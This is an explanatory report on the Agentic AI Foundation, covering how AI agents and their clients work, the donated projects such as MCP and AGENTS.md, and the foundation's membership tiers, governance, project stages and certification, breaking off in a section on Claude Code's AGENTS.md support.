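# The Agentic AI Foundation and the donation of agent specifications

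## AI agents, their interfaces and what it means to donate a specification

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) is an industry body that hosts shared formats and open-source software for AI agents. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that also hosts the Linux kernel and the cloud software Kubernetes, formed it on 9 December 2025 as a fund with its own members and budget. Three companies donated its first projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data. OpenAI donated AGENTS.md, a format for the written guidance that coding agents load. Block, the company behind Square and Cash App, donated goose, a complete agent. By 22 October 2026, the AAIF hosted ten projects.

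Most of these projects define part of how agents receive instructions or connect to other systems, so the people who can change them have some influence over how agents behave. People disagree about whether donating the projects spreads that influence or concentrates it. The answer depends on how agents work and what a donor hands over.

### How an agent works

An AI agent is a model run in a loop by software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The model takes in text and produces text; by itself it cannot open a file or send a message. The software around it, the client, assembles the text that the model receives, carries out the actions that the model's output requests, and feeds back the results. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and goose are all clients. (Engineers also use the word "harness".)

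Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, sets practical thresholds instead of choosing one definition. Among other things, a system had to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own, choose its own tools and have write access to a computer.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an engineer's account of the cycle. The client builds a prompt around the user's request. The prompt includes general instructions for the model, a description of each available tool, a note on which folders the agent may change, and the contents of any instruction files. An instruction file is a text file that tells an agent how to work in a given project. The model then returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". For a tool call, the client executes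 it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times before the model gives a final answer and the turn ends.

Everything reaches the model through one growing prompt. Each item in the initial prompt has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. Codex gives the developer role to its rules about folders and permissions, and the user role to project guidance. The client determines the tools and the general instructions, while the model provider's server writes the system message and decides the order of all three. When one company makes the client and another runs the model, both shape the prompt before the user's first message is added.

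### One task, several interfaces

A protocol is a set of rules for messages between systems. A specification is a written description of a format or protocol that independent products can implement. A single piece of work can involve several of them.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why an online shop rejects valid postcodes. Part of the fault is in the shop's code and part is in an address-lookup service that another company runs, so the agent has to fix a bug and then open a ticket in that company's system.

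The client first looks in the project for an instruction file, which might give the command that runs the tests. AGENTS.md is the shared format for such files. The shop may also keep a procedure for reporting faults to suppliers, and Agent Skills is a shared format for such reusable procedures.

Next the client sends the prompt to the model through an API, the set of requests that one program accepts from another. For years companies copied OpenAI's API without a common written standard. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* quotes a December 2025 post in which Simon Willison, co-creator of the web framework Django, complained of "dozens of slightly incompatible implementations". Codex uses a different OpenAI interface, the Responses API, and works with any server that implements it. Open Responses, another AAIF project, is a shared format for the link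 between client and model.

The model then requests a search of the code, the client performs it, the model proposes an edit, the tests fail, and a second edit passes. This loop doesn't need a standard made for agents, because the client issues ordinary commands through a shell, the text interface that programmers have used for decades.

The ticket, by contrast, is stored on someone else's computers. If the supplier runs an MCP server, a program that offers a list of operations and accepts calls to them in MCP's format, the client can add "create ticket" to the model's list of tools and pass the model's call to the server. For permission, MCP can use OAuth, an older standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without giving it a password. Bolin points out that the restricted environment in which Codex runs shell commands does not extend to MCP tools, which have to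 enforce their own limits.

The supplier might instead have its own agent for handling faults. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets independent agents find each other and delegate tasks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes features of A2A that MCP lacks. An "Agent Card" lists an agent's skills and network address, and each task has a state, such as submitted, working, completed or failed. The shop's agent could hand over the complaint and check on it later. If the shop permits a fault report but no changes to its account, the companies deploying the agents have to make sure that this limit still holds when the supplier's agent calls its own tools through MCP.

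Several of these links may also have a gateway, which is software that sits between agents and the models, tools or other agents they call and can route, log or refuse requests. The AAIF hosts two gateways, agentgateway and Agent Router. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) treats MCP, A2A, AGENTS.md and skills as layers of a stack rather than competitors, because they cover different boundaries of the same system.

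### Why companies want a common protocol

Without a common protocol, each client needs a separate connection to each tool it uses, with its own handling of permissions and errors. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026) calls this the "M×N integration problem". Ten clients and 100 tools need up to 10 × 100 = 1,000 custom connections. If every client and tool implements the same protocol, they need 10 + 100 = 110 implementations. Adding another tool then takes one implementation instead of up to ten custom connections.

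The work a protocol saves depends on the number of clients and tools. One client with 100 tools needs 100 custom connections or 101 protocol implementations, so a protocol saves nothing. An implementation can also take more work than a custom connection, and Anthropic concedes that MCP needs a little more investment at the start. If ten clients each connect to the same 100 tools, they need 1,000 custom connections or 110 implementations, so the protocol takes less work as long as one implementation takes less than about nine times the work of a custom connection. The real number of tools is far larger. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) puts it at over 170,000 for MCP.

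The arithmetic is an argument for having some common protocol, not for any particular protocol or author. But Bucknall and colleagues note that protocols have network effects, so each adopter gains more as others adopt. A specification may be voluntary, yet a product that departs from a popular one loses access to everything built to work with that specification. The group that defines the specification therefore holds power over the ecosystem "without any formalised authority".

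### What a donor hands over and what it keeps

When a company donates a project to a foundation, it transfers the project's name, infrastructure and formal governance, but usually not ownership of the text. *Host Your Project*, a guide from LF AI & Data, another Linux Foundation body, explains that maintainers transfer the trademark but not the copyright, because the open licence already lets everyone use the work. Under the Model Context Protocol's governance document, copyright holders also keep their copyright in new contributions.

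The licence gives the practical permissions that a transfer of copyright might otherwise give. MCP's code and specification contributions come under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use, copy, change and redistribute them. Anyone may also "fork" the project, meaning copy it and develop it separately. This freedom existed before the donation, because Anthropic had released MCP as open source a year earlier, in November 2024.

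Patents stay with their owners too. Under the Apache licence, each contributor gives users permission to use any of its patents that its contribution necessarily infringes. A user who sues, claiming that the work infringes a patent, loses that permission. The permission is tied to the contributed work, so a company that writes its own implementation from the specification alone may have less certain protection than one that reuses the project's code.

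Donation does transfer the trademark. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Communities and Trademarks* (2020) explains that a licence lets anyone fork the code but doesn't give them the project's name. MariaDB, for example, grew out of the same code as the database MySQL and had to build its own brand. A single company that owns a project's name can decide which rival products may use it, so the Linux Foundation or one of its legal entities takes ownership and lets the project's community set the rules.

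The domain and the code repository also pass to the foundation. In a presentation to prospective projects, the Linux Foundation (2023) listed logos, trademarks, domains and repositories as "potential control points", and observed that companies generally do not trust one another to own them. A repository's administrator can remove people's access to it, and the domain's owner can decide which text visitors find as the official one. The AAIF's sister foundations offer examples of how such assets are handled. LF AI & Data's *Technical Project Getting Started Checklist* has new projects transfer the trademark, website domain, social media handles and presence on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. Academy Software Foundation's *GitHub* policy puts Linux Foundation staff in charge of its projects' GitHub accounts, and LF Energy's *Project Websites* rules require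 the Linux Foundation to own the domain.

The donor keeps its engineers, and so keeps much of the capacity to work on the specification. When Anthropic donated MCP, the Model Context Protocol (2025) project announced that the company would continue to invest in development and maintain core infrastructure. MCP gives maintainer posts to individuals, so engineers who change employers keep their posts, though their salaries still come from an employer.

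Donating a specification may barely change who has the final say over it. The same announcement promised that the Linux Foundation would not dictate MCP's technical direction and that the existing maintainers would continue to decide it. The project's Lead Maintainers can veto any decision by the other maintainers. There is an external check on changes to the governance rules, which need approval from both the maintainers and LF Projects, LLC, a Linux Foundation entity.

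### Open licences, open governance and kinds of standards body

An open licence sets out what outsiders may do with the current version of a project, while open governance concerns who decides what goes into the next one. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF* describes many projects as "technically open but effectively controlled by one organization", which it considers acceptable for a product but a liability for infrastructure. The right to fork is a weaker remedy for a protocol than for ordinary software. A dissatisfied company can lawfully publish its own variant of MCP, but the variant is of little use while everyone else's tools follow the original.

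It is less clear how open the governance has to be. The Linux Foundation requires hosted projects to separate business governance from technical governance and to let anyone take part in the technical work without paying, but it is flexible about how projects make decisions. LF AI & Data defines open governance as one in which no single company or individual is in control, yet the Model Context Protocol project describes its two Lead Maintainers as final decision makers in the tradition of the "Benevolent Dictator for Life". Being hosted by a foundation is therefore poor evidence of how a project makes decisions.

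Standards bodies differ in a similar way. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish formal standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Telecommunication Union, from consortia, which are industry-led and lack government recognition. They class both the AAIF and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet protocols, as consortia. The AAIF has paying member organisations, whereas the IETF has no members and anyone may join its work as an individual. MCP began in another class, standards that a single company develops and promotes. Its donation moved it into a consortium but did not make it a formal standard.

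Formal status does not guarantee that a specification will be used. In the 1980s ISO and an international telecommunications committee developed a suite of network protocols called Open Systems Interconnection, with the backing of the European Community and large vendors. It lost to TCP/IP, the protocols of today's internet, which researchers and universities were already running and which many of the ISO committees were using to coordinate their work by email by the early 1990s.

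### Four control points

A control point for agents is any place where someone can determine what agents are told, what they can reach or what they do by default. The term covers more than the domains and trademarks on the Linux Foundation's list.

The text of the specification defines which messages and fields exist. If it leaves out a safeguard, that safeguard will work only between products whose makers have separately agreed on it. Maintainers control the text, regardless of who owns the copyright.

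The makers of products that read the specification also choose how to apply it. Codex, for example, gathers user instructions from several sources and places the more specific ones later in the prompt. A specification can state duties that it cannot enforce. MCP's text requires that users "explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations", but Bucknall and colleagues find that responsibility for this falls on downstream developers and users. The client's developer decides whether a request for consent appears on screen and how much it explains.

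Control also lies with the companies that train the models. A label that ranks one instruction above another has an effect only if the model responds to it, and a tool call works only if the model produces it in a format the client can read. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Donating a specification doesn't change who controls the models or decides how they are trained.

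Finally, there are the gateways, registries and certificates that others must pass through. A gateway's operator can block a call that the specification permits. A registry is a catalogue where clients and users find servers or agents, and its operator decides what to list. MCP has an official registry, but Anthropic also runs a directory for Claude, which held over 75 connectors when Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* appeared and over 200 MCP servers by April 2026. A certificate attests that a product conforms to a standard, and is enforced through the trademark. After a meeting in Berlin in March 2017, companies and developers working on Kubernetes spent months defining what a conformant version had to do. The Linux Foundation owns the Kubernetes name and can withhold it from commercial products that don't conform.

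## How the Agentic AI Foundation is governed and paid for

### Three competitors and their reasons

Anthropic first built MCP for its own teams. By December 2025, a year after the protocol's public release, developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it. Competitors were building products on a protocol whose name and repository Anthropic owned.

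Anthropic, OpenAI and Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which published a statement from each of them at the launch. Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer at the time, said that donating MCP would keep it open and neutral as it became critical infrastructure. Manik Surtani, who then ran open source at Block, described a choice between agent technology that stays closed "for the benefit of few" and technology built on open standards. Nick Cooper, who leads OpenAI's work on protocols, wanted the development of agents to become more predictable, interoperable and safe. OpenAI also warned, in a passage quoted in Open Future's *Why Wikimedia Needs a Seat at the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), that agents could end up in incompatible silos without common conventions and neutral governance.

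These reasons also fit the companies' commercial interests. A model is worth more to customers when it can connect to more tools. Goose works with any company's model, so Block gains if tools don't depend on a single model maker.

Surtani has since left Block to become the AAIF's chief technology officer, under executive director Mazin Gilbert. Obot.ai, a smaller member, donated its MCP Dev Summit conferences and a podcast at the launch, so the foundation has run events from the beginning.

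### Growth in members and projects

The AAIF started with 49 members: eight Platinum, 18 Gold and 23 Silver. On 24 February 2026 it announced that another 97 organisations had joined, for a total of 146 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the Linux Foundation body that hosts Kubernetes, attracted fewer than half as many new companies in its first six months, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). David Nalley works for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and chairs the AAIF's Governing Board.

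The Agentic AI Foundation had 190 members in May (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026), 247 in August (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026), and 305 in the latest count, given on 22 October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Membership growth overstates funding growth, since 18 of the 58 newest members joined in the free tier.

Over the same period, the number of hosted projects rose from three to ten. The last four came in October, when the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced donations from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba.

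| Project | What it is | Donor or origin | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Protocol that connects AI applications to tools and data | Anthropic | December 2025 |
| AGENTS.md | Format for instruction files | OpenAI | December 2025 |
| goose | Complete agent that works with any model | Block | December 2025 |
| agentgateway | Gateway for traffic between agents, models and tools | Solo.io | 2026 |
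| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Protocol by which agents find each other and delegate tasks | Google | 2026 |
| Agent Router | Gateway from applications to models and MCP tools | Envoy AI Gateway (the project's former name) | 2026 |
| Agent Skills | Format for reusable procedures | Anthropic | October 2026 |
| Open Responses | Shared format for requests to models and their replies | OpenAI | October 2026 |
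| OpenEnv | Framework for environments in which developers train and test agents | Hugging Face | October 2026 |
| OpenSandbox | Platform for running agents and their code in isolation | Alibaba | October 2026 |

Six of the ten projects began at Platinum members. Others came from Alibaba, a Gold member, and from Solo.io and Hugging Face, which joined as Silver members, so a company doesn't need a guaranteed board seat to have a project accepted.

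### What members pay and what they get

The Agentic AI Foundation sells membership in three paid tiers and offers a fourth without charge.

| Tier | Annual dues | Place on the Governing Board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, with a limit of eight members and no places available | A guaranteed seat for each member |
| Gold | $200,000 | A shared seat, for which members nominate candidates and hold an election |
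| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | None |
| Associate | Free, for approved non-profit, academic and government bodies | None, and no vote |

The eight Platinum members are AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Silver members' fees depend on how many employees they have, rising from $5,000 for fewer than 100 through $10,000, $20,000 and $40,000 to $75,000 for 5,000 or more. The AAIF counts everyone employed by the ultimate parent company, so a small subsidiary of a large group pays the large group's rate. These fees are for existing members of the Linux Foundation. Others have to join it first, which adds between $5,000 and $20,000 to what they pay.

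Besides the seat, Platinum members can nominate people for officer posts, serve on every standing committee and have private advisory sessions with the Linux Foundation. In spring 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page offered them "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects", along with full voting rights on key governance decisions. The newer description is "direct input" on strategy, project approvals and policy, with the seat still guaranteed.

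Gold members get an annual strategy meeting with the foundation's leaders, and Silver members get quarterly office hours. A Platinum member may submit up to six posts a year to the AAIF's blog, a Gold member up to four and a Silver member up to two.

At list prices, the eight Platinum members together pay $2.8 million a year (8 × $350,000). The AAIF has announced at least 50 Gold members: 18 at the launch, 18 in February, four in May, at least three in August and seven in October. If all of them have stayed and pay the list price, they contribute at least $10 million a year (50 × $200,000). The Gold tier would then contribute more than three times as much as the Platinum tier, though its members share one seat.

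Associate members include the U.S. Army, Sandia National Laboratories, the University of Washington and Consumer Reports. They can take part in technical work and propose working groups. Some non-profits have paid to join instead, including the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and became a Silver member in February 2026.

The Gates Foundation joined in September 2026 as the AAIF's first philanthropic organisation, and its adviser Matt Vasey took a seat on the board, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes the Gates Foundation*. A month later the AAIF listed the Gates Foundation among its new Gold members. Gold members can nominate a candidate for the shared seat, chair working groups and attend the annual strategy meeting, but they do not get a seat of their own. It is unclear whether Vasey took over the shared seat or holds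 an additional one.

The two organisations say that the Gates Foundation's membership should bring the needs of low-income countries into the development of agent standards. The Gates Foundation is also sponsoring the first MCP Dev Summit in Africa, in Nairobi, and helping people from across the continent to attend. Membership gives it a say in the AAIF's plans, but it would still have to persuade a project's maintainers to change that project's specification.

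### The board, the committee and the working groups

The Governing Board sets the strategy and budget and gives final approval to new projects. In July 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page named eight people. Seven came from Platinum members, though the page listed nobody for Block. The eighth, Zhong Wu of Shopify, had represented the Gold members since January. Nalley was chair and April Kyle Nassi of Google was treasurer. Some members sent engineers or product managers, while Anthropic sent an intellectual property lawyer.

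The AAIF has a charter, which takes precedence over the list of membership benefits. Neither the membership page nor the AAIF's guide to project proposals gives the share of votes that a board decision needs. The rules of LF AI, the Linux Foundation body that preceded LF AI & Data, give some idea of what is usual. Decisions there need a simple majority at a meeting with a quorum, or a majority of all voting representatives in an electronic vote. If the board is tied, the chair may ask the Linux Foundation for help.

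A separate document typically limits a board's power over projects. The Linux Foundation's membership agreement for another of its funds, for example, leaves technical oversight to each project's technical charter. If the AAIF follows this pattern, its board can refuse to admit a project or to spend money on it, but can't rewrite a specification by vote. This would fit what is known of MCP, whose maintainers kept control of its technical direction after the donation.

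The Technical Committee reviews proposed projects and sets the requirements for admission. In February 2026 the board appointed to it one representative from each of the eight Platinum members. The committee still had this make-up in July, when the Agentic AI Foundation listed an Anthropic engineer as chair and a Microsoft engineer as co-chair. Gold members share a seat on the board but have none on this committee. Anyone may watch the committee's biweekly meetings, live or recorded.

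Below these two bodies are seven working groups, which draft proposals for the board and the committee. Their subjects are:

- identity and trust
- accuracy and reliability
- workflows and process integration
- agentic commerce, in which agents buy and sell
- security and privacy
- observability and traceability, which concern records of what an agent did
- governance, risk and regulatory alignment

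The identity group, for example, considers how one agent can pass permissions to another and how a person can stay involved in the decision. The Agentic AI Foundation tells prospective contributors that the working groups are "where priorities actually get set".

AAIF documents differ on who may lead working groups. In the same February post, Nalley wrote both that a Platinum member chaired each group and that the chairs came from the Platinum and Gold tiers. By May, all seven chairs listed on the Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* page worked for Gold members (two each for Cisco and IBM, and one each for Shopify, Runlayer and Diagrid). Platinum members OpenAI and Google held two of the seven co-chair posts. In June, Pineda (2026) wrote in *A Stronger Voice* that members in general could chair groups, and the current list of benefits includes eligibility for both Gold and Silver members.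 Eligibility therefore appears to have widened during 2026, although no Silver member held a post in May.

### From proposal to hosted project

Anyone can propose a project to the Agentic AI Foundation, whether or not they belong to a member organisation. Applicants submit a public form on GitHub, where they can follow the proposal's progress. The foundation's staff help them prepare a presentation to give at a Technical Committee meeting. The committee looks for projects with real users, active contributors, good security practices and a realistic plan for the next six to 12 months.

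A proposal needs votes from more than half of all committee members, not just those present, which means five of the eight. Anthropic, OpenAI and Block can't admit a project by themselves, and any four members can stop one by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. If the committee approves a project, the Governing Board makes the final decision. A rejected project can apply again after three months if it has made tangible progress.

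An accepted project then goes through onboarding to meet Linux Foundation standards. It can get resources such as paid GitHub and Cloudflare services, and a place at the foundation's events. Its donor doesn't receive membership or a board seat in return. Alibaba, for instance, has donated OpenSandbox but has no representative of its own on the committee that reviews new projects.

### Sandbox, Growth and Impact

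Until the summer of 2026 the AAIF had two stages for active projects, Growth and Impact, and even the lower one required successful production use "at a wide scale". In September, Surtani announced a third stage below them, called Sandbox, in *Catch Them Early* (2026). He explained that the AAIF had copied its entry requirement from CNCF, which began with mature software that many companies were already adopting. MCP, A2A and goose met the requirement easily, but many newer projects did not.

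Surtani says the AAIF kept receiving projects like a popular developer tool with good benchmark results but a single maintainer, and a framework for long-running agents whose founding company still wrote most of the code. The AAIF had to turn such projects away or stretch the definition of Growth. Surtani argues that this was the wrong time to exclude them, because shared governance is easier to set up before a project has many users and competing interests. He cites the merger of OpenTracing and OpenCensus, two CNCF-era projects for tracing requests through software, which he says was difficult because of governance rather than technology.

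A project can now enter Sandbox if it has working software, a named and active maintainer, and either some early outside interest or a credible argument that the ecosystem needs it. It receives standard infrastructure and a neutral home, but no funding, marketing or security scanning.

To move up to Growth, a project must meet three conditions. Two unaffiliated organisations must use it in production. Contributors from at least two organisations must have changed its code over six months. A sponsor on the Technical Committee must accept its written growth plan, which includes the project's own definition of what Impact would mean for it. Only the Impact stage now requires wide-scale use.

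Surtani acknowledges that a foundation can use a lower entry bar to collect projects and look more important. To guard against this, the committee checks on each Sandbox project after six months, and if the project hasn't applied for Growth within 12 months, the committee starts discussing whether to archive it. The AAIF promises to publish how many projects it accepts, promotes and archives each year. Surtani suggests that if the foundation has archived none after two years, it is being too conservative.

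The 12-month deadline works better against abandoned projects than against projects dominated by one company. As Surtani describes the conditions, contributors must come from two organisations, but there is no limit on how much of the work one organisation may do. A company could write 95% of the changes and still meet that condition if a second organisation supplied the rest. Surtani concedes that the two-organisation requirement and the deadline are judgement calls, and he has invited people to challenge them.

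### The MCP certification

The AAIF also offers a certificate, the Model Context Protocol Associate (MCPA). It is for people, unlike the Kubernetes programme, which certifies products. Passing shows that a developer has some knowledge of MCP, but not that their software follows the specification.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Introducing the MCPA* describes a beginner's qualification that lasts two years. The exam is a supervised, 120-minute online test with multiple-choice questions and no formal prerequisites. An advisory council whose members include experts from Anthropic, Google, AWS, Microsoft, Block, GitHub and Hugging Face helped shape it. According to the Linux Foundation's *Model Context Protocol Associate (MCPA)* page, 26% of the exam covers how clients and servers interact and 24% covers security and governance, including permissions and consent. The rest covers uses of the protocol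 (20%), its basic concepts (16%) and its architecture (14%).

The exam gives the AAIF some influence over what developers learn, but a company can release an MCP client or server without employing anyone who has passed it. A conformance programme for products would give the AAIF more control. Nalley wrote in February that MCP's maintainers were working on conformance testing, and the spring version of the membership page offered Gold members early access to "conformance programs".

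### Are the seats for sale?

The day after the launch, Melvin Carvalho criticised the dues on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body. He quoted the Platinum benefits, called the AAIF "a pay for access model" and wondered whether there was room for a royalty-free standards effort alongside it. Cornejo (2025) replied that W3C and the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source organisation, also charge fees, mostly to pay their administrative staff.

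That fairly answers a complaint about fees, but it doesn't address the benefits Carvalho had quoted, a guaranteed board seat and influence over which projects the foundation accepts. An organisation can charge for its running costs without offering either. Platinum seats are no longer for sale. The eight companies that took them at the beginning presumably keep them for as long as they pay, and Gold is now the highest level a new member can buy.

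Alek Tarkowski, writing for Open Future, was more concerned about who held the seats. MCP is meant to let agents use other people's data and content, but Tarkowski counted five big AI companies among the eight founding members and nobody representing freely shared knowledge such as Wikipedia. He expected that rules suited to AI agents would be unfair to the sources those agents use, and he urged the Wikimedia movement to seek a place. A non-profit could join the discussions through the free Associate tier, but it would not have a vote.

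Defenders of the AAIF reply that maintainers, not funders, decide technical matters. The foundation says it handles infrastructure and visibility while "the project team keeps doing the work". Surtani says of the foundation as a whole that no single company controls the outcome. The voting rules support his claim, since each Platinum member has one of the eight votes on the Technical Committee.

The reply is convincing about the text of a specification, because a company can't get a new field added to MCP by paying $350,000. But the Platinum members choose which projects the foundation adopts, and if two formats compete, adopting one gives it publicity and a claim to neutrality that the other lacks.

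The companies that fund the AAIF often also maintain its projects, sometimes through the same people. Cooper sits on the board for OpenAI and is a core maintainer of MCP. The creator of goose represents Block on the Technical Committee. Anthropic employs both that committee's chair and David Soria Parra, one of MCP's lead maintainers. A company outside the Platinum tier can also seek influence by assigning engineers to a project until they earn maintainer posts. The AAIF wouldn't charge it for this, but one experienced engineer can cost as much in a year as a Gold membership.

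## AGENTS.md, the instruction file for coding agents

AGENTS.md is the smallest of the AAIF's three founding projects. It consists of a file name, a location and a few rules about which instructions take precedence. A developer writes the file once, and any client that supports the format can load it and pass its text to the model.

### The format

Developers write the file in Markdown, a simple way of marking headings, lists and code in plain text. The AGENTS.md website compares it to a README, the file that most software projects provide for human readers. A README usually explains what a project is and how to install it. An AGENTS.md file adds details that a coding agent needs but that might clutter a README, such as exact build commands.

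The format has no required fields. The website suggests a project overview, build and test commands, code style, testing instructions and security considerations, but authors can use any headings they like. It gives these rules for placing the files and resolving conflicts:

- The main file goes in the top folder, or root, of the repository.
- Subfolders can have AGENTS.md files of their own. If two files conflict, the one closest to the file being edited takes precedence.
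- An explicit request from the user in the chat overrides every AGENTS.md file.

Nested files are meant for large repositories that contain several packages. OpenAI's main repository had 88 AGENTS.md files when the website's authors counted them.

According to the website, an agent will also try to run any relevant tests listed in the file and fix failures before it finishes. This is an expectation about how products will behave, since the file itself can't run anything.

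### An example, from loading to action

Imagine a website, Harbour Tides, that publishes tide tables. The root of its repository contains this AGENTS.md file:

```markdown
# Harbour Tides

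## Tests
- Before finishing, run `make test`. It takes about ten minutes.

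## Station data
- Do not edit `data/stations.json`. A script generates it.
- To change a station, edit `data/stations.csv`, then run `make stations`.
```

A subfolder, `api`, holds the code that answers requests from other websites. It has a shorter file:

```markdown
# API
- Before finishing, run `make test-api` instead of the full tests.
```

A developer starts a client in the root folder and reports that the tide times for Port Ellis are an hour late. The client finds the root AGENTS.md file and puts its text into the prompt along with the developer's request. The model responds with a tool call to search for "Port Ellis", and the client runs the search. The station appears in both data files with the wrong time zone.

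Without the instructions, the model might well correct `stations.json`, because the website takes its data from there. The script would overwrite that correction the next time someone ran it. With the instructions in the prompt, the model is more likely to edit `stations.csv` and request `make stations`. The client runs that command, perhaps after asking the developer for permission, and returns the output. The model then requests `make test` and gives its final answer once the tests pass.

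If the fault is in the `api` folder instead, the two files give different instructions about tests. The nearer one takes precedence, so the agent should run `make test-api` unless the developer has asked it not to run any tests.

The format doesn't prevent the agent from editing `stations.json`. If the model requests that edit, the client will make it unless a separate permission rule forbids it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". For blocking an action regardless of what the model decides, the documentation recommends a hook, a program that the client runs at a fixed point, such as before a tool call.

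Real files contain similar instructions. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026), a guide published by the AAIF, gives the example of Kubo, a peer-to-peer file-sharing program. Kubo's AGENTS.md file includes an instruction to use `make build`, because an experienced programmer could reasonably choose the usual command, `go build`, which would leave out settings that the program needs. The file for Microsoft's Azure toolkit for Go lists actions that need a person's approval, such as approving a release or changing a licence.

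Kearns suggests asking whether each instruction would change what the agent does. "Write clean code" fails this test, and so does a note naming the project's language when its files make that obvious.

### Origin and adoption

Before AGENTS.md, makers of coding agents chose their own names for instruction files. Cursor used `.cursorrules`, Windsurf used `.windsurfrules` and Cline used `.clinerules`. A team that used several agents had to copy the same guidance into several files and keep the copies consistent.

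The AGENTS.md website credits the format to a collaboration among the makers of OpenAI's Codex, Google's Jules, Cursor, Factory, and Amp, a coding agent that began at the software company Sourcegraph. The site's instructions for moving from an earlier name, AGENT.md in the singular, are to rename the file and leave a link under the old name so that older tools can still find it.

The website doesn't describe each company's contribution. OpenAI created the repository under its own GitHub account on 19 August 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The Agentic AI Foundation also says that OpenAI released the format that month. OpenAI could therefore donate the project, even though other companies had helped develop it.

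*AGENTS.md Emerges as Open Standard for AI Coding Agents*, an early InfoQ report by Krzaczyński, put adoption at more than 20,000 GitHub repositories. On 9 December 2025, the AAIF reported more than 60,000 open-source projects. The AGENTS.md website still gives "over 60k" without a date, so the number is probably about a year old.

The AAIF's announcement didn't explain how the projects were counted. If the figure counts public repositories that contain the file, it includes projects whose developers have since stopped using agents and leaves out private company code. GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again, are a more recent measure of interest. The AGENTS.md repository had 4,133 stars in late August 2025 and 24,075 in July 2026, but a star doesn't show that someone uses the format.

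### What OpenAI donated and who maintains it

OpenAI had little to hand over. The format's rules fit on one web page, and the repository holds a sample file and the code for a basic website. The website's copyright notice now names "AGENTS.md a Series of LF Projects, LLC", a unit of the Linux Foundation entity that holds project assets, and refers visitors to that entity's trademark policy. As with MCP, outsiders could already copy and change the contents, because OpenAI had released the repository under the open MIT licence.

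It is unclear who can now change the format. Neither the website nor the Agentic AI Foundation's project page names any maintainers or describes a procedure for accepting changes. MCP, by contrast, has a governance document and two Lead Maintainers with a veto.

Contribution figures measure only how many people have worked on the repository. In July 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md* page listed 293 contributors from 119 organisations. An early snapshot from the Linux Foundation recorded 49 active contributors in one quarter, eight of whom made more than half of the contributions. None had continued from one quarter to the next. This would fit a project where many people each make one small change, but the repository was so new that few had had time to return.

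The format appears to have changed little since the donation. The website's sample file still has the instructions for testing and for submitting changes that Ecosyste.ms recorded in August 2025. The AAIF has added advice such as Kearns's guide and has published small experiments on how the files affect agents' work. The number of clients that load the file has changed more than the format.

### Which clients load it

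At its launch, the AAIF listed Amp, Codex, Cursor, Devin, Factory, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Jules and VS Code among the format's adopters. Support varies between products, as the AGENTS.md website's setup notes and Anthropic's documentation show. The table also draws on agentconfig-ing.pages.dev, which tracks changes to coding agents, and on guides by the coding agent maker Augment Code and the software consultancy SSW.

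| Client | Project instructions it loads |
|---|---|
| Codex | AGENTS.md, and also CLAUDE.md if a team adds that name to the settings |
| Cursor and OpenCode | AGENTS.md |
| GitHub Copilot | AGENTS.md, with `copilot-instructions.md` for guidance that applies only to Copilot |
| Warp | AGENTS.md, which replaced WARP.md as the main file in March 2026 |
| Gemini CLI and Aider | AGENTS.md, once the user has named it in the settings |
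| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md, or AGENTS.md if the project has no CLAUDE.md |

A repository can contain AGENTS.md and still keep most of its guidance in another company's format. The repository for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has a short AGENTS.md that refers agents to the project's Copilot instructions. Kearns presents this as a sensible way to keep two sets of guidance from diverging, but notes that clients may handle such references differently.

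### Claude Code's late support

Anthropic co-founded the AAIF in December 2025, but Claude Code did not load AGENTS.md directly until September 2026. Until then, Anthropic's documentation stated that "Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, not AGENTS.md". The GitHub user DylanLIiii had asked for support in *Feature Request*, arguing that the name CLAUDE.md was too specific to one product. By June 2026 the request had received more than 5,270 reactions, and yurukusa (2026) called it the largest open feature request for Claude Code.

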